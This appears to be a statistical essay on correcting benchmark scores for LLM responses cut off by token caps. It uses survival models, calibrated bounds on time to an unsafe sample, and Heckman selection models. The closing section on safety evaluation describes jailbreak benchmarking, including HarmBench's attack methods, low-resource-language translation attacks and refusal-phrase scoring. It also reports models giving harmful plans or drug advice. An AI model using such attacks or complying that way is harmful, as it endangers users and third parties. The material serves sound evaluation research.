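The study used 2,787 competition problems from MATH, 1,400 to fit the model and 1,387 to test it. Ten model configurations answered each problem ten times, which produced 278,700 responses. The cap was 4,096 tokens, and 3.42% of responses hit it. The prompt asked for step-by-step working, but thinking mode was off, so the responses were much shorter than typical reasoning traces.

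CRATER has one hazard for right answers ($k=1$) and one for wrong answers ($k=2$). With length measured as a fraction $s$ of the cap, the hazard for a question with features $x$ and configuration $m$ is

$$h_k(s \mid x, m) = \exp\{x^\top\beta_k + \log s + \alpha_{km}(s)\}.$$

The first term raises or lowers the hazard depending on the question, the second is a time trend common to all configurations, and the third lets each configuration depart from that trend. To get the features, Jiang, Fang and Yu used an embedding model to turn each question's text into 4,096 numbers, then reduced these to the ten combinations that best separated the benchmark's difficulty levels and subjects.

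The likelihood, which measures how well the hazards fit the data, uses both finished and cut-off responses. A response that ends at length $s$ with outcome $k$ contributes $h_k(s)\,U(s)$, the rate of outcome $k$ at that length multiplied by the chance of reaching it. A cut-off response contributes only $U(1)$, the chance of still running at the cap. The fitting procedure also penalises changes of slope in $\alpha_{km}$ to keep the curves from fitting noise.

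To test the predictions, they used the integrated Brier score. This is the squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0), averaged over right and wrong answers and over every budget up to the cap. Lower is better:

| Version of the model | Questions used for fitting | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full CRATER | 0.0738 | 0.0910 |
| Without question features | 0.0909 | 0.0973 |
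| With hazards constant over length | 0.0782 | 0.0939 |
| With neither | 0.0937 | 0.0996 |

On new questions, the question features reduced the error by only 6.4%, and the changing hazards reduced it by only 3.0%. On the questions used for fitting, the question features reduced the error by 19%, so much of what the model learned from those questions did not carry over to new ones. That is unsurprising, since the model fitted ten combinations of 4,096 numbers using only 1,400 questions.

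Based on the coefficients, an increase of one standard deviation in the main difficulty feature roughly halves the hazard of a right answer but lowers the hazard of a wrong one by only about 7%. Harder questions thus lead to longer responses and more errors mainly because right answers arrive more slowly, not because wrong answers arrive faster.

For all ten configurations, the hazard of a right answer rises early and then falls. For the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models and Gemma4 31B, the hazard of a wrong answer eventually exceeds it, so a response that finishes late is more likely to be wrong than right. Among responses that finish near length $t$, the share of right answers is $h_1(t)/(h_1(t)+h_2(t))$. The share just below the cap is a reasonable guess for cut-off responses that would have finished just above it.

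These are the outcomes on the 1,387 test questions, with percentages calculated from the published counts:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hit the cap | Finished-only score | Share of failures that hit the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 12% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 94.8% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 98.1% | 64% |
| Gemma4 26B | 94.7% | 1.7% | 3.6% | 98.2% | 68% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 91.6% | 1.5% | 6.8% | 98.4% | 82% |
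| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 97.7% | 83% |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.3% | 11.7% | 0.9% | 88.2% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.2% | 12.8% | 2.0% | 86.9% | 13% |
| Gemma4 E4B | 82.0% | 15.3% | 2.7% | 84.3% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 77.9% | 21.9% | 0.2% | 78.0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.2% | 25.1% | 0.7% | 74.7% | 3% |

Jiang, Fang and Yu conclude that stronger models mostly fail by running out of tokens and weaker ones by answering wrongly. They note one exception, Gemma4 31B, which scores highest and rarely hits the cap. The pattern probably depends as much on response length as on model strength. The four strong models that often run out of tokens average between 867 and 1,229 tokens per response, compared with 595 for Gemma4 31B. With a higher cap, those four would finish many of their cut-off responses, with either right or wrong answers.

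The ranking also depends on which score is used. Gemma4 31B is first on the within-budget score but fifth on the finished-only score, where Qwen3.5 35B leads. For Qwen3.5 35B to have the higher eventual score, at least 83% of its 948 cut-off responses would have to end in right answers, or 88% if all 44 of Gemma4 31B's cut-off responses did. CRATER can't determine which model has the higher eventual score, because it models only the first 4,096 tokens. An evaluator also doesn't need CRATER to produce the table, since every response had the same cap and counting was enough.

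The survival model is more useful for predicting results on new questions at untested token budgets. One application uses it to choose a language model and token budget for each question. Compared with always using Gemma4 31B at the full cap, this cut the cost by 53% and lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 96.4%. However, Jiang, Fang and Yu invented the prices, basing them on model size. When they gave every model the same base price, the saving fell to between 6% and 12%, and accuracy dropped by more than the limit they had set.

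CRATER's predictions for single questions are less reliable than its averages. If each attempt at 512 tokens had the predicted chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed on 90.1% of questions. The observed figure was 51.4%. CRATER gives similar chances to questions with similar features, but a reasoning model tends to solve one of them nearly every time and another almost never. A further correction, fitted to the repeated attempts, lowered the prediction to 52.1%.

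Repeated attempts also affect the margin of error, because ten responses to the same question provide less information than ten responses to different questions. Jiang, Fang and Yu therefore estimated uncertainty by resampling whole questions, each with all its responses. An evaluator who uses the simpler estimators should do the same.

### Counting attempts until an unsafe response

Survival analysis can also measure something other than length. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, count how many responses a model gives to a prompt before one of them is unsafe. If response $j$ is unsafe when $Y^j = 1$, the time to unsafe sampling is

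$$T = \min\{j \ge 1 : Y^j = 1\}.$$

The number of attempts replaces the number of tokens, and the sampling budget replaces the cap. If a model gives an unsafe response once in a million attempts, ten attempts will almost certainly produce none. The evaluator then knows only that $T > 10$, so recording the prompt as safe would be a mistake.

Davidov and colleagues don't try to estimate $T$ exactly. They calculate a lower bound $\hat{L}(X)$ for each prompt $X$, so that for 90% of new prompts the first unsafe response should come no earlier than the bound. The formal aim is

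$$P\big(T \ge \hat{L}(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is 10% in this case. Because the bound depends on a random sample of data, the guarantee itself holds only with a chosen probability, $1-\delta$.

The evaluator first trains a regression model on many responses to each training prompt to predict quantiles of $T$. The 10% quantile, for example, is the number of attempts by which 10% of similar prompts would have produced an unsafe response. Because these predictions may be wrong, the evaluator uses a separate set of calibration prompts to estimate the error rate, which is how often an unsafe response arrives before the predicted number of attempts. The evaluator then chooses the highest quantile for which the estimated error rate is at most 10%, both at that quantile and at all lower ones.

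In the calibration step, the evaluator designs the censoring by deciding how many responses to sample for each prompt, whereas patients leave a medical study for reasons the researchers don't control. Each calibration prompt gets either no samples or enough to check its predicted quantile, up to a maximum $M$. A smaller nonzero number would waste responses, because it could not show whether the prediction held.

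Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of sampling prompt $i$ and $f_i$ the number of attempts needed to check it. Since the evaluator sets $\pi_i$, the correct weight for each sampled prompt is exactly $1/\pi_i$, with none of the guesswork of ordinary inverse probability weighting. Large weights make the estimate noisy, so the method minimises the average weight within the budget $B$:

$$\min_{\pi} \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{1}{\pi_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i f_i\,\pi_i \le B.$$

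The solution makes $\pi_i$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{f_i}$, up to a maximum of 1. A prompt that needs four times as many attempts is half as likely to be selected.

The guarantee holds for any language model and even if the regression model is poor. Successive responses to one prompt can also depend on each other, as when an attacker keeps revising a request. But the evaluator must fix the sampling limits before seeing any responses, and the bound on coverage includes an allowance for error:

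$$1 - \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2 + 5}{n}\log\frac{1}{\delta}},$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration prompts and $\gamma$ the largest possible weight. With 20,000 calibration prompts and $\delta = 5\%$, the allowance is about 3 points if $\gamma = 1$ and about 18 points if $\gamma = 10$. In the second case, a nominal 90% bound comes with a guarantee of only about 72%.

The method did much better than this in practice. Davidov and colleagues first tested it on 100,000 simulated prompts, most of them risky. The uncalibrated predictions missed the 90% target, while the optimised method stayed close to it and varied little over 20 runs. A simpler scheme that set sampling limits regardless of the prompt fell well short at small budgets.

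The next experiment used 99,442 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for measuring toxic output, and about 30 million completions from Llama 3.2 1B. This time the uncalibrated bounds were too low, which shows that they can err in either direction. The optimised method again stayed near 90%, and its bounds became higher, and so more informative, as the budget grew.

The guarantee is an average over all prompts. Coverage could average 90% while being 95% for nine-tenths of the prompts and 45% for the rest, so an evaluator who picks the prompts with the highest bounds can't assume that 90% of those bounds hold. The guarantee also requires new prompts to resemble the calibration prompts, and attackers' prompts may not. An automatic classifier decided which completions were toxic, and Davidov and colleagues tested only one small model on real prompts, so the results provide little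 evidence about rare failures in leading models.

### Beyond the largest cap

None of these methods can show what would happen beyond the largest cap without an added assumption. In the ten-response example, 34% were right and 42% were unfinished by 8,000 tokens, so the estimated eventual score could be anywhere from 34% to 76%. More responses under the same caps would make those figures more precise but would not narrow the range.

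Responses stuck in repetition loops make extrapolation especially hard, because some of them will never finish. Medical statisticians have a similar problem with patients whose disease will never return. Their *cure models* divide the population into a share $p$ who will never have the event and a remainder who eventually will:

$$U(t) = p + (1-p)\,U_0(t).$$

For language models, $p$ would be the share of responses that would never finish, and $U_0(t)$ the survival function of the rest. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) states that estimating $p$ reliably requires observation to continue until nearly everyone who will have the event has had it. An evaluator would therefore need a cap longer than almost every response that eventually finishes, and can't confirm from the capped run alone that the cap is long enough.

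Suppose that 34% of responses are unfinished at 8,000 tokens, 22% at 16,000 and 16% at 32,000, so the share falls by 12 points and then by 6. If each further doubling reduces the share by half as much as the one before, the share levels off at 10%, and a cure model would treat those responses as endless. If each later drop is instead three quarters of the one before, every response eventually finishes. The data up to 32,000 tokens fit both patterns equally well.

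A survival curve that looks flat near the cap is also weak evidence that the remaining responses would never finish. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging by eye can overstate the share of subjects who will never have the event. In the coding results for Qwen3.8-27B, some responses that were unfinished even at 128,000 tokens later finished.

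When the trace text is available, an evaluator can reduce this uncertainty by treating an exact repetition loop as a third competing outcome, alongside right and wrong answers. The unfinished share then contains only responses that might still have reached an answer. Some repetitive responses recover, so the evaluator should let a sample of the loops run longer before counting the rest as failures.

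## Correcting for selection with Heckman-style models

An exact loop is easy to recognise, but many influences on a response aren't recorded. For example, a model may find a shortcut early in its trace, which makes the response both shorter and more likely to be right. Weighting the finished responses can't remove the resulting bias, because it adjusts only for traits in the results file. Economists had the same problem with wage data and dealt with it by modelling the selection.

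### From wages to answers

An economist who studies how education affects married women's wages sees wages only for the women who work. Women with little education tend to take a job only if they expect unusually good pay, as Cook, Lee and Newberger (2021) explain in *On identification and estimation of Heckman models*. The observed wages for this group are therefore higher than the group as a whole could earn, which makes education seem to raise wages less than it does.

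*Sample selection bias as a specification error* (Heckman, 2013, a reprint of a 1979 article) treats selection bias as the result of leaving a variable out of an ordinary regression. It corrects the bias by estimating the missing variable and adding it to the regression.

In an evaluation, finishing within the cap corresponds to having a job, and the score corresponds to the wage. Most of the finished attempts at hard questions are ones that went unusually well, so scoring only finished attempts makes hard questions look easier than they are.

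Machine-learning researchers already use the method for other kinds of missing outcomes. *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias* (Du, Wu and Tong, 2021) applies it to cases like predicting college achievement, which can be observed only for admitted students. No one appears to have published work applying it to cut-off responses from language models, so that use is still a proposal.

### The two equations

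The original model is for a graded score, such as a mark out of 100 for a written report. It has one equation for the score and one for finishing:

$$Y = X\beta + \varepsilon, \qquad S = 1 \text{ if } Z\gamma + u > 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

$X$ contains the recorded traits that affect the score, such as difficulty. $Z$ contains the recorded traits that affect finishing, normally all of $X$ plus the token cap. The terms $\varepsilon$ and $u$ stand for everything unrecorded. The model assumes that they follow a bivariate normal distribution with standard deviations $\sigma$ and 1, respectively, and correlation $\rho$. A positive $\rho$ means that attempts that finish despite a low predicted chance of finishing tend to score better than their traits predict.

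Joint normality lets us write $\varepsilon = \rho\sigma u + e$, where $e$ averages zero and is independent of $u$. A response finishes when $u > -Z\gamma$, so the average of $\varepsilon$ among finished responses is $\rho\sigma$ times the average of $u$ above that point. For a standard normal variable with density $\phi$ and cumulative distribution $\Phi$,

$$E[u \mid u > -c] = \frac{1}{\Phi(c)}\int_{-c}^{\infty} u\,\phi(u)\,du = \frac{\phi(c)}{\Phi(c)} = \lambda(c),$$

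because the derivative of $\phi(u)$ is $-u\,\phi(u)$. Putting the pieces together gives

$$E[Y \mid X, Z, S=1] = X\beta + \rho\sigma\,\lambda(Z\gamma).$$

Economists call $\lambda$ the inverse Mills ratio. It is the variable missing from an ordinary regression on the finished responses, and it grows as finishing becomes rarer. The last column below assumes $\rho = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 10$ points:

| Share that finishes | $\lambda$ | Finished-only mean is too high by |
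|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.03 | 0.1 points |
| 90% | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 1.16 | 5.8 |

When 70% of responses finish, the error is $0.5 \times 10 \times 0.50 = 2.5$ points. Under the same assumptions, the cut-off responses average 5.8 points below the overall mean, so the two groups differ by 8.3 points. Multiplying this gap by the 30% cut-off rate again gives 2.5 points, consistent with the earlier error formula. The Heckman model estimates the gap, which that formula takes as given.

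### The two-step estimator

The evaluator first fits a probit regression to all attempts, using the normal distribution to model the probability that each one finishes. This gives an estimate of $\gamma$, which the evaluator uses to compute $\lambda$ for each attempt. The evaluator then runs an ordinary regression of the score on $X$ and $\lambda$, using only the finished responses. The coefficient on $\lambda$ estimates $\rho\sigma$. Averaging $X\hat\beta$ over all attempts, including the cut-off ones, gives the estimated eventual score.

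Suppose an evaluator randomly gives half of 1,000 attempts a low cap, under which 50% finish with a mean score of 74. The other half get a high cap, under which 90% finish with a mean of 71. With no other traits, the estimator only has to solve two equations for the eventual mean $\mu$:

$$74 = \mu + 0.80\,\rho\sigma, \qquad 71 = \mu + 0.20\,\rho\sigma.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $\rho\sigma = 5$, so $\mu = 70$. The finished-only mean falls as the cap rises, and the size of that fall shows how strong the selection is. The normal curve extends the trend to the responses that even the high cap cut off.

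The usual standard errors for the second regression are wrong because $\lambda$ is itself an estimate. Toomet and Henningsen (2008), in *Sample Selection Models in R*, give the corrected formula and free software that applies it. Maximum likelihood fits both equations at once instead of in two steps, and is more precise if the assumptions hold. Toomet and Henningsen note that in 1976 the two-step calculation cost $15 of computer time and maximum likelihood $700, but today the choice depends on which is more stable.

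### Right-or-wrong answers

Most benchmarks mark answers right or wrong, so a normal curve can't describe the score directly. The bivariate probit model with sample selection assumes instead that an answer is right when $X\beta + \varepsilon > 0$, where $\varepsilon$ now has standard deviation 1. The manual for Stata's *heckprobit*, a command that fits this model, gives the probability of each result. In the table, $\Phi_2(a, b; \rho)$ is the chance that two standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$ fall below $a$ and $b$:

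| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Finished and right | $\Phi_2(X\beta,\, Z\gamma;\, \rho)$ |
| Finished and wrong | $\Phi_2(-X\beta,\, Z\gamma;\, -\rho)$ |
| Cut off | $\Phi(-Z\gamma)$ |

The software finds the values of $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\rho$ that make the observed results most likely. The predicted eventual accuracy on a question is then $\Phi(X\beta)$. Adding $\lambda$ to a probit regression, by analogy with the two-step method, is only an approximation here.

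Selection can bias right-or-wrong scores more than it biases the scores in the example with marks out of 100. If 70% of responses finish, $\rho$ is 0.5, and accuracy would be 60% if every response were allowed to finish, then accuracy on the finished responses alone is about 70%. The cut-off responses would have been right only 36% of the time.

A small evaluation may provide almost no information about $\rho$. Stata's example of the command uses 95 households, 59 of which have an observed outcome. The estimate of $\rho$ is −0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.999 to 0.962.

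### Using the recorded lengths

The finished-or-not equation throws away information, because the results file also says how long each finished response was. Heckman's wage data were similar, since they recorded the hours of the women who worked. Economists call a model that uses such a measurement a type 3 Tobit. For a response of length $T$ with cap $C$, the length equation could be

$$\log T = W\delta - \tau u,$$

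where $W$ contains traits that affect length and $\tau$ is the spread of log length. The minus sign keeps the meaning of $u$, so a positive value is a response shorter than its traits predict. A response finishes when $T \le C$, which makes the index in the selection equation

$$Z\gamma = \frac{\log C - W\delta}{\tau}.$$

To estimate this model, the evaluator fits the length equation to all attempts, using the exact length of each finished response and treating each cut-off response as longer than its cap. This gives a value of $u$ for every finished response, and the evaluator then regresses their scores on $X$ and $u$. No further correction is necessary, because once $u$ is known, whether a response finished adds no information about its score. *Essays on Sample Selection, Self Selection and Model Selection* (Hsu, 1998) develops corrections of this type.

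Suppose the typical length is 8,000 tokens, $\tau$ is 0.7, $\rho\sigma$ is 5 points and the cap is 16,000. About 84% of responses finish. A response of 4,000 tokens has $u = 0.99$ and an expected score five points above the overall mean. The cut-off responses have an average $u$ of −1.52, so their predicted score averages 7.6 points below the overall mean.

When answers are scored right or wrong, the second regression is a probit. The cmp program, described in Roodman (2009), *Estimating fully observed recursive mixed-process models with cmp*, can fit length and outcome together because it allows a different type of equation for each. Competing-risks hazards also use length and outcome, but they cover lengths only up to the largest cap. The Tobit model extends past that cap only by assuming that the relationship between length and score stays the same.

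### Why the selection equation needs its own variable

An exclusion restriction is the assumption that some variable in $Z$ affects finishing but not the score. Without one, $\lambda$ depends only on the traits already in $X$. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (Mai and Wu, 2023) points out that $\lambda$ is close to a straight line over a wide range, so it is hard to distinguish from $X\beta$. If models finish hard questions less often and also score lower on them, the evaluator can separate the effect of difficulty from that of selection only through the slight curve in $\lambda$, which comes from the assumption of normality.

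Toomet and Henningsen show the effect with 500 simulated cases and a true correlation of −0.7. With a variable that affected only selection, they estimated −0.54, with a standard error of 0.15. Without it, they estimated −0.13, with a standard error of 0.73. The estimate recovered to −0.77 when they made the predictor vary ten times as much, so that nearly all cases were observed at one end of its range and almost none at the other. A benchmark with questions from trivial to nearly impossible might work the same way, but only if one equation describes the scores on all the questions.

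The length model doesn't strictly need an exclusion restriction, because two attempts with identical traits can differ in length.

Using an invalid exclusion variable can be worse than using none. Cook and colleagues cite simulations in which doing so gave worse estimates than ordinary regression. Prompt length may be an invalid exclusion because long prompts may be harder to answer correctly, in addition to leaving less room in the context window. The correction would then attribute some of that difficulty to selection.

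### Random caps as instruments

A randomly assigned token cap is a much better candidate. A higher cap lets more responses finish, which the evaluator can check from the cut-off rates. Random assignment also makes the cap independent of difficulty, luck and everything else in $u$ and $\varepsilon$. If the model can't detect the cap, the cap can't change the answer the response would eventually have reached.

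The token cap is not a valid instrument if the model adapts to its budget, because the cap then affects the score directly. A model told that it has 8,000 tokens may skip its final check and make more mistakes. The evaluator may also change the model's behaviour unintentionally. In Kraishan's test of GPT-5.1, for example, the service converted the reasoning ceiling into an effort level, so the ceiling would be a poor instrument.

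Part of this condition can be tested by comparing a group of responses capped at 8,000 tokens with a group capped at 32,000. The two groups should have about the same share of responses that finish within 8,000 tokens, and about the same share that finish by then with a correct answer. A clear difference would mean that the cap changes how the model responds. Matching shares would support the condition, but they wouldn't rule out changes that appear only in longer responses.

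Scoring partial answers also breaks the condition. Nie and colleagues' extractor found more right answers in unfinished traces when the cap was higher, so the cap changed the recorded scores of responses that never finished. Before fitting a Heckman model to such data, the evaluator has to mark those responses as cut off and remove their scores.

### Running everything at the larger cap

If the evaluator can use the larger cap for half of the attempts, they could consider using it for all of them. In the example with two caps, the corrected score of 70 has a standard error of about 0.65 points. Using the larger cap for all 1,000 attempts would give a finished-only mean of 71, with a standard error of 0.3 points but a bias of one point. So the correction would still be worthwhile, provided its assumptions hold.

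But the correction doesn't need random caps in that case. Replaying the high-cap run at the lower cap gives both means from the same attempts and reduces the standard error of the corrected score to about 0.36. The only advantage of random caps is that they use fewer tokens. If 99% of responses finished under the high cap, the uncorrected bias would be about 0.1 points, too small to justify any of these models.

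The correction is also weakest where it would be most useful. *Tobit and Selection Models* (Arellano, 2008) examines what we can learn without assuming normality. If the instrument takes many values, we can learn how the outcome varies with $X$, but not its overall level unless some cases are almost certain to be observed. If the instrument takes only two values, we generally can't learn even how the outcome varies with $X$.

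An evaluator usually wants the overall level, because it determines the average score. They can estimate it by using a cap that nearly every response fits within, which makes the correction unnecessary, or by assuming normality. The correction is therefore useful when many responses exceed even the largest available cap, or when the provider has withdrawn the model. In those cases, the estimate depends heavily on the normality assumption.

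### A test against weighting

The closest recent test comes from Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, which used neural networks trained on data with missing outcomes. In a simulation, Howe made outcomes less likely to be observed in one part of the data and varied the correlation between the unrecorded influences on selection and outcome. Each method produced intervals that should contain 90% of outcomes. These are the results at $\rho = 0.9$, in the regions where at most 30% of cases were observed:

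| Method | Instrument | Share of outcomes inside the interval | Average error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Yes | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Inverse probability weighting | Yes | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Heckman, two-step | Yes | 88.9% | 0.002 |
| Heckman, two-step | No | 40.3% | 0.778 |
| Heckman, maximum likelihood | No | 84.7% | 0.582 |

Weighting did worse than no correction, even though Howe used the true probabilities of selection. It puts the most weight on the cases that were least likely to be observed, which have the most unusual outcomes. An evaluator who gives extra weight to the few responses that finish on hard problems runs the same risk.

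The last row shows that interval coverage alone can be misleading. Without an instrument, maximum likelihood covered 84.7% of outcomes only because its intervals were very wide. Its average error was larger than the random variation in the outcomes (a standard deviation of 0.5), and it estimated the correlation at 0.14 instead of 0.9.

The simulated influences followed the bivariate normal distribution that the correction assumes, so 88.9% is close to a best case. Howe also used a known rule with an instrument to remove outcomes from real data on Californian house prices and wine quality. In the regions with few observed cases, the two-step method's calibration error was 0.051 for houses and 0.138 for wine, compared with 0.235 and 0.252 for weighting. These results are better evidence than the simulation, although Howe still designed the selection.

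Howe then applied the model to published benchmark results, which are incomplete because researchers choose which datasets to report. Howe had no instrument, and in 8 of 13 fits the estimate of $\rho$ hit its limit of 1 or −1, a sign that the data could not determine it. The other estimates differed in sign, with 0.87 for one pair of image datasets and −0.90 for machine translation. An evaluator who fits the model to a run with one common cap and no length equation would have much the same difficulty estimating $\rho$.

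### Normality and fragile estimates

The main objection to the Heckman model is that its errors may not be normally distributed. Toomet and Henningsen simulated strongly skewed errors in a related model with a valid exclusion restriction. They estimated one intercept at −0.71 (standard error 0.04) when its true value was zero. In an evaluation, an error in the intercept makes the estimated average score wrong.

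In reply, Cook and colleagues point to simulations in which the selection model does surprisingly well with non-normal errors as long as the exclusion restriction is valid. This is somewhat reassuring for an evaluator who uses random caps, but reasoning models' response lengths can be far from normal. In the entropy study, one model's responses fell into a short group and a very long one, which a single bell curve can't describe even on a log scale. Exact loops should again count as failures and stay out of the fit, because the selection model would treat them as long responses that might still be right.

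Random caps also let the evaluator check the model directly. The evaluator fits it without data from the highest cap, predicts the finished-only and within-budget scores at that cap, and compares them with the observed scores. If a model fitted to responses capped at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens can't predict the results at 32,000, there is little reason to trust its predictions for an unlimited run.

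A second objection is that the estimates can depend on details of the calculation. The likelihood can have several peaks, and software may stop at one that isn't the highest. Toomet and Henningsen refitted a textbook example on women's wages from different starting values and found a much higher peak than the published one. The two-step method avoids this problem but can give impossible values, such as a correlation of 1.15 in another of their examples.

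Cook and colleagues recommend fixing $\rho$ at a series of values and fitting the rest of the model at each. With a valid exclusion restriction, this helps find the global maximum of the likelihood. Without one, the procedure can't estimate $\rho$, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on $\rho$.

The invented models A and B from the discussion of scores show how this works. A finished more often, but B's finished answers were more often right. Under the bivariate probit, with the same $\rho$ for both, their eventual scores would be:

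| $\rho$ | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 90% | B |
| 0.25 | 79% | 87% | B |
| 0.5 | 78% | 83% | B |
| 0.75 | 77% | 75% | A |

B leads unless the correlation $\rho$ exceeds about 0.7. This threshold is more informative than the worst-case bounds, which run from 63% to 93% for B and overlap with A's. But $\rho$ could differ between the two models, so the evaluator should also try unequal values.

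Some conclusions don't depend on how cut-off responses are graded. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested whether open models follow a stated scoring rule, with replies capped at 256 tokens. It regraded every cut-off reply first as an abstention and then as a wrong answer. The score stayed below zero for every model version, which was enough to support the main finding without a selection model.

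For less clear-cut results, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, offer a compromise between bounds and a full model. They had language models read customer-service conversations and estimate features related to the missing customer ratings. These estimates narrowed the bounds on the average rating by about 89%. Among customers with the same true rating and recorded traits, the estimates had to be unrelated to whether the customer left a rating, but they didn't have to be accurate.

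An evaluator with full traces could try this by having a language model judge the first 4,000 tokens of every response, finished or not. The condition would be harder to meet than with customer ratings, because a slow start would probably lower the judge's score and also makes a cut-off more likely, even when the answer would eventually have been right.

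## Comparing models on safety and behaviour

When a test measures accuracy, dropping the cut-off responses usually makes a model look better than it is. In a safety test, truncation can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is, depending on whether the model writes more when it refuses or when it complies, and on how the judge, usually another language model, scores unfinished text.

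### Refusals, harmful replies and length

A refusal often takes a few sentences, while a harmful reply may be a plan with several steps. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to people who want help gaining power or taking it from others. In one example, glm-5.2 refused a US user in two sentences but gave a Chinese user a four-phase plan for nearly the same request.

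If a model usually behaves like this, a token cap cuts off mostly harmful replies. The earlier formula for the error of the finished-only score, $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,S)/P(S=1)$, still applies, but $Y = 1$ now means that a reply is harmful. Harmful replies finish less often, so the covariance is negative and the rate of harm among finished replies is too low. Counting the cut-off replies as safe lowers the rate further.

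Some harmful replies, however, are very short. In *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026), simulated users describe a serious illness, say they will treat it themselves and ask which medicine to take. A harmful reply only has to name a drug. In one conversation, GPT-5.4 first refused with a long list of emergency advice, then two turns later named an antibiotic in a three-sentence reply. A tight cap would have cut off the refusal but not the harmful reply, so dropping cut-off responses would have made the model look more dangerous.

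Whether a reasoning model's output is truncated usually depends more on the length of the trace than on the length of the answer. A model may think for thousands of tokens about a borderline request and then refuse in one line. To find the likely direction of the error, the evaluator can run a pilot with a high token cap and compare the total token counts of refusals and harmful replies.

The same cap can also make a model look too cautious. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 harmless requests and refuses 50, and the cap cuts off 300 of the answers but none of the refusals. The true refusal rate is 5%, but the rate among finished responses is 50 out of 700, or 7.1%. If the judge counts unfinished answers as refusals, the rate is 35%.

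### An example with 1,000 harmful requests

In an invented example, two models each receive 1,000 harmful requests. Model A is a reasoning model that would comply with 300 of them if every response could finish. The output cap cuts off 180 of these harmful replies and 35 of the 700 refusals. Model B complies with 200 requests and never reaches the cap.

The results file for Model A therefore contains 120 harmful replies, 665 refusals and 215 cut-off responses. These are the rates of harmful compliance under four ways of treating the cut-off responses:

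| Treatment of cut-off responses | Model A | Model B | Model that looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 12.0% | 20.0% | A |
| Drop | 15.3% | 20.0% | A |
| Let them finish | 30.0% | 20.0% | B |
| Count as harmful | 33.5% | 20.0% | B |

Counting the cut-off responses as safe puts the wrong model ahead, and so does dropping them. If they had finished, 180 of the 215 (84%) would have been harmful, compared with 15.3% of the responses that did finish. Dropping them helps only a little because it amounts to assuming that both groups have the same rate of harm.

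The evaluator can't see that 84% in the results file, but can calculate worst-case bounds on Model A's rate of harmful responses, which are 12.0% and 33.5%. Model B's 20.0% lies between them, so the results do not settle which model is safer. Model A is more dangerous if more than 80 of its 215 cut-off responses (37%) would have been harmful. Rerunning a random 50 of them with a much higher cap would probably produce about 42 harmful replies (84%), far above the 37% threshold.

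### How judges score unfinished text

Before reasoning models were common, researchers had noticed that output length affects safety scores. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 automated methods for getting past a model's safeguards, using 33 models and defences. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful behaviour. Earlier papers had often calculated it by searching the reply for set phrases. With that method, the number of tokens the tested model generated could change the rate by up to 30%. Papers had used different lengths, so their results were not comparable.

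Mazeika and colleagues fixed the output length at 512 tokens and proposed a measure that depends less on length. Their limit suited the models of 2024 but would be a poor choice for a reasoning model. In the GSM8K test described earlier, the same limit cut off most of Qwen3-8B's responses in thinking mode.

A common version of the phrase search counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no refusal phrase, such as an apology. Truncation can remove a refusal phrase but not add one, so if the model's output is otherwise the same, a tighter cap can raise the measured success rate but not lower it. An empty reply also counts as a successful attack, because it contains no refusal phrase.

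Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, showed that the phrase search can badly misjudge replies that don't answer the request. They translated 50 harmful requests into less common languages, sent them to three open models and translated the replies back. The phrase search counted 96.0% of the attacks as successful, while a language model that judged whether the replies were specific and convincing counted 2.7%. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed only translated the request back into English. Repetitive or unfinished text would cause the same kind of error.

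A judge that looks for useful help makes the opposite mistake. Martorell and colleagues told theirs to record a refusal when nothing significant in the reply advances the request. That is reasonable for evasive answers, but it also covers empty replies and repetition loops. The two rules would probably treat unfinished replies as follows:

| What the cut-off reply contains | Search for refusal phrases | Judge that looks for useful help |
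|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the trace used all the tokens | Harmful | Refusal |
| A repetition loop | Harmful | Refusal |
| A general introduction, with the harmful details still to come | Harmful | Refusal |
| The first steps of harmful instructions | Harmful | Harmful, if the steps are detailed enough |
| A refusal that stops partway through its advice | Refusal | Refusal |

An evaluator can often work out the direction of the error from truncation by asking whether more text could change the verdict. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) classifies a response as unsafe if either the trace or the answer contains harmful content. Later text cannot reverse an unsafe verdict under this rule, so truncation can only cause the judge to miss harm, provided the judge applies the rule consistently.

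Other behaviours are identified by something missing from the text, so a cap can make them appear where they otherwise wouldn't. *LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) tested whether models correctly open and close blocks of code in formatted documents. A document cut off inside a block looks like a failure to close it, even if the model would have closed it a line later. Lee and Kang therefore dropped every response that reached the cap of 7,168 tokens. This prevents false failures, but it makes their rates finished-only scores. Long documents with many blocks offer more chances for a mistake, so the true failure rate may be higher.

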